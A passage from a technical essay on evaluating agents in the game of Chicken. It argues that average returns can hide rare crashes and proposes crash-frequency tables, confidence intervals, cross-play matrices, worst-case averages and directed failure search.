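The number of games matters because agents see the previous outcome in every round except the first. A pair might therefore coordinate well from the second round on but crash in some of its first rounds. The test includes only 100 first rounds per pair, so it could easily miss a problem that affects 1% of them. A test without crashes also doesn't show what the agents do after one.

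In a matrix game, if both agents' probabilities of going straight are known, researchers can multiply them to get the crash frequency in a single round without sampling. Lu and colleagues calculated payoffs from the probabilities in this way, so their results have no sampling noise from individual rounds, but the results still vary between runs.

The same approach would work for language models that answer with one token, since they assign a probability to every possible token. Agents that remember only the last round see just five prompts, one for the first round and one for each possible previous outcome. Garcia Segura and colleagues published those probabilities for the untrained model. When N means swerve and M means go straight, it swerves in 41% of first rounds. In later rounds, it swerves 40% of the time if both players swerved in the previous round, 71% if only it swerved, 37% if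 only it went straight, and 61% after a crash.

If we treat every answer other than N as going straight, two copies of that untrained model would therefore crash in about 35% of first rounds and, in a long game, in about 22% of all rounds. The calculation needs ten numbers and no simulated games. With the corresponding numbers for the trained agents, readers could calculate even crash frequencies far below 0.01%.

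### Better measures

The most useful addition would be a table showing, for every run, the share of rounds that ended in each of the four joint outcomes. It would give the crash frequency directly, whatever the payoffs. This matters most in games like those in *Melting Pot*, where the same average return can result from a wide range of crash frequencies.

Studies should also report a confidence interval for the crash frequency, because estimates based on a few events are very uncertain. Two crashes in 20,000 independent rounds give an estimate of 0.01%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.001% to 0.036%. From that result, researchers could not tell whether the agents crash at the mixed-equilibrium rate or three times as often.

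A third option is to average only the worst few percent of returns. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* trains agents on such a measure, but the measure is also useful for testing. At the mixed equilibrium with the -100 payoffs, a player averages -0.01 over all rounds and -1.99 over its worst 1%. In the example with two crashing runs out of ten, the worst 20% of runs average -100.

The worst-case average depends on the share of results it covers. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, the worst 5% of rounds average 0 whether the agents crash in 5% of rounds or in 25%, so crash frequency is easier to interpret in Chicken. The worst-case average is more useful in games such as Reddi and Vinnicombe's grid world, where an episode can go badly in different ways, and it doesn't require a definition of a crash. Neither measure can reveal crashes that don't occur in the sample.

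A cross-play matrix is the natural way to report crashes between unfamiliar partners. Each row is one run's player 1, each column is one run's player 2, and each cell gives that pairing's crash frequency. The diagonal contains the pairs that trained together. With ten pairs in fixed roles, the diagonal would be all zeros, and crashes would appear where an aggressive player 1 meets an aggressive player 2. An average over the matrix would hide that the same few agents are involved in every crash.

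The matrix requires no extra training. Testing the 90 new pairings for 2,000 rounds each would take 180,000 rounds. The 90 results are not independent, because they come from only 20 agents. If player 1 had gone straight in eight of the ten runs instead of five, 16 pairings would crash instead of 25. The interval should therefore reflect the number of training runs.

### Searching for failures

Uesato and colleagues argue that testers should look for failures deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. They trained a neural network to predict how likely an agent was to fail from a given starting point. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used data from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. They then drew many random starting points, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

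They tested the method on simulated driving, where a failure was any collision with a wall, and on the simulated human body. In each case they evaluated five agents. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure:

| Task | Random testing | Directed search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Human body | 110,000 | 33 |

For the human body, that cut the expected search time from about three days to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

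To estimate how common failures are, rather than just find them, Uesato and colleagues tested the agent more often from risky starting points, then gave each failure less weight the more they had oversampled its starting point. For the simulated human body, this method took 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

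Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the human-body agent taken from different stages of training, even after more episodes than the training had used. It therefore gave no basis for choosing between those 36. The version chosen by the directed method was at least three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Average returns in Chicken likewise give no basis for choosing between methods that all score 0.

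The method depends on earlier versions of an agent failing in similar ways to the final one, which may not hold in Chicken. Early in training, two agents crash because they haven't settled into roles. Later, an agent that always goes straight crashes when it meets another that does the same, and a predictor trained on the early crashes might miss this. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. They suggest running random tests alongside it, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

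One-round Chicken also has no starting points to search over, because every game begins the same way. Testers would have to vary the co-player, the history or the wording. Results from Garcia Segura and colleagues suggest that varying the wording is promising. They checked all 325 pairs of capital letters as labels for the two actions, looking for co-players with particular starting habits. When T meant swerve and F meant go straight, the untrained model swerved only 11% of the time after a crash, compared with 82% for T and K. Running the same check on trained agents would show whether any labels or histories make a yielding agent go straight.

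### The case for averages

The average return already includes every crash, weighted by its penalty. If a crash really is as bad as losing 100 points, two agents with the same true average are equally good, even if one crashes more often and earns more when it doesn't crash. Someone who accepts the payoffs can choose between them without knowing how often each one crashes.

Crash frequency alone can also be misleading. Consider a game that pays 1 to each player if both swerve, -1 to each if they crash, and 8 to the one who goes straight and 0 to the other if only one swerves. A pair that always swerves never crashes and earns a total of 2 points per round. A pair that crashes in 10% of rounds and has exactly one player swerve in the rest earns an average of 7. If the payoffs are right, the second pair is better, but a ranking by crash frequency would put it last.

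This defence works only if the penalty for a crash is set correctly. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that considers causing one accident worse than losing 100 million miles of faultless driving. It should reject any car that causes an accident more than once per 100 million miles. If its engineers set the penalty at only a million miles' worth of driving, a car could crash up to 100 times as often as that limit and still have a positive average return. Clipped rewards cause the same problem, because the recorded average leaves out most of the penalty for a crash.

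Whether average returns hide rare crashes also depends on the number of trials. Suppose a pair crashes in 0.01% of rounds and each player loses 10,000 points in a crash. Each player then loses an average of 1 point per round to crashes. But a test of 2,000 independent rounds has an 82% chance of containing no crash, so it would usually show no loss. If it did include a crash, the estimated loss would be at least 5 points per round. The true average accurately summarizes the risk, but a test of this length would almost never produce it.
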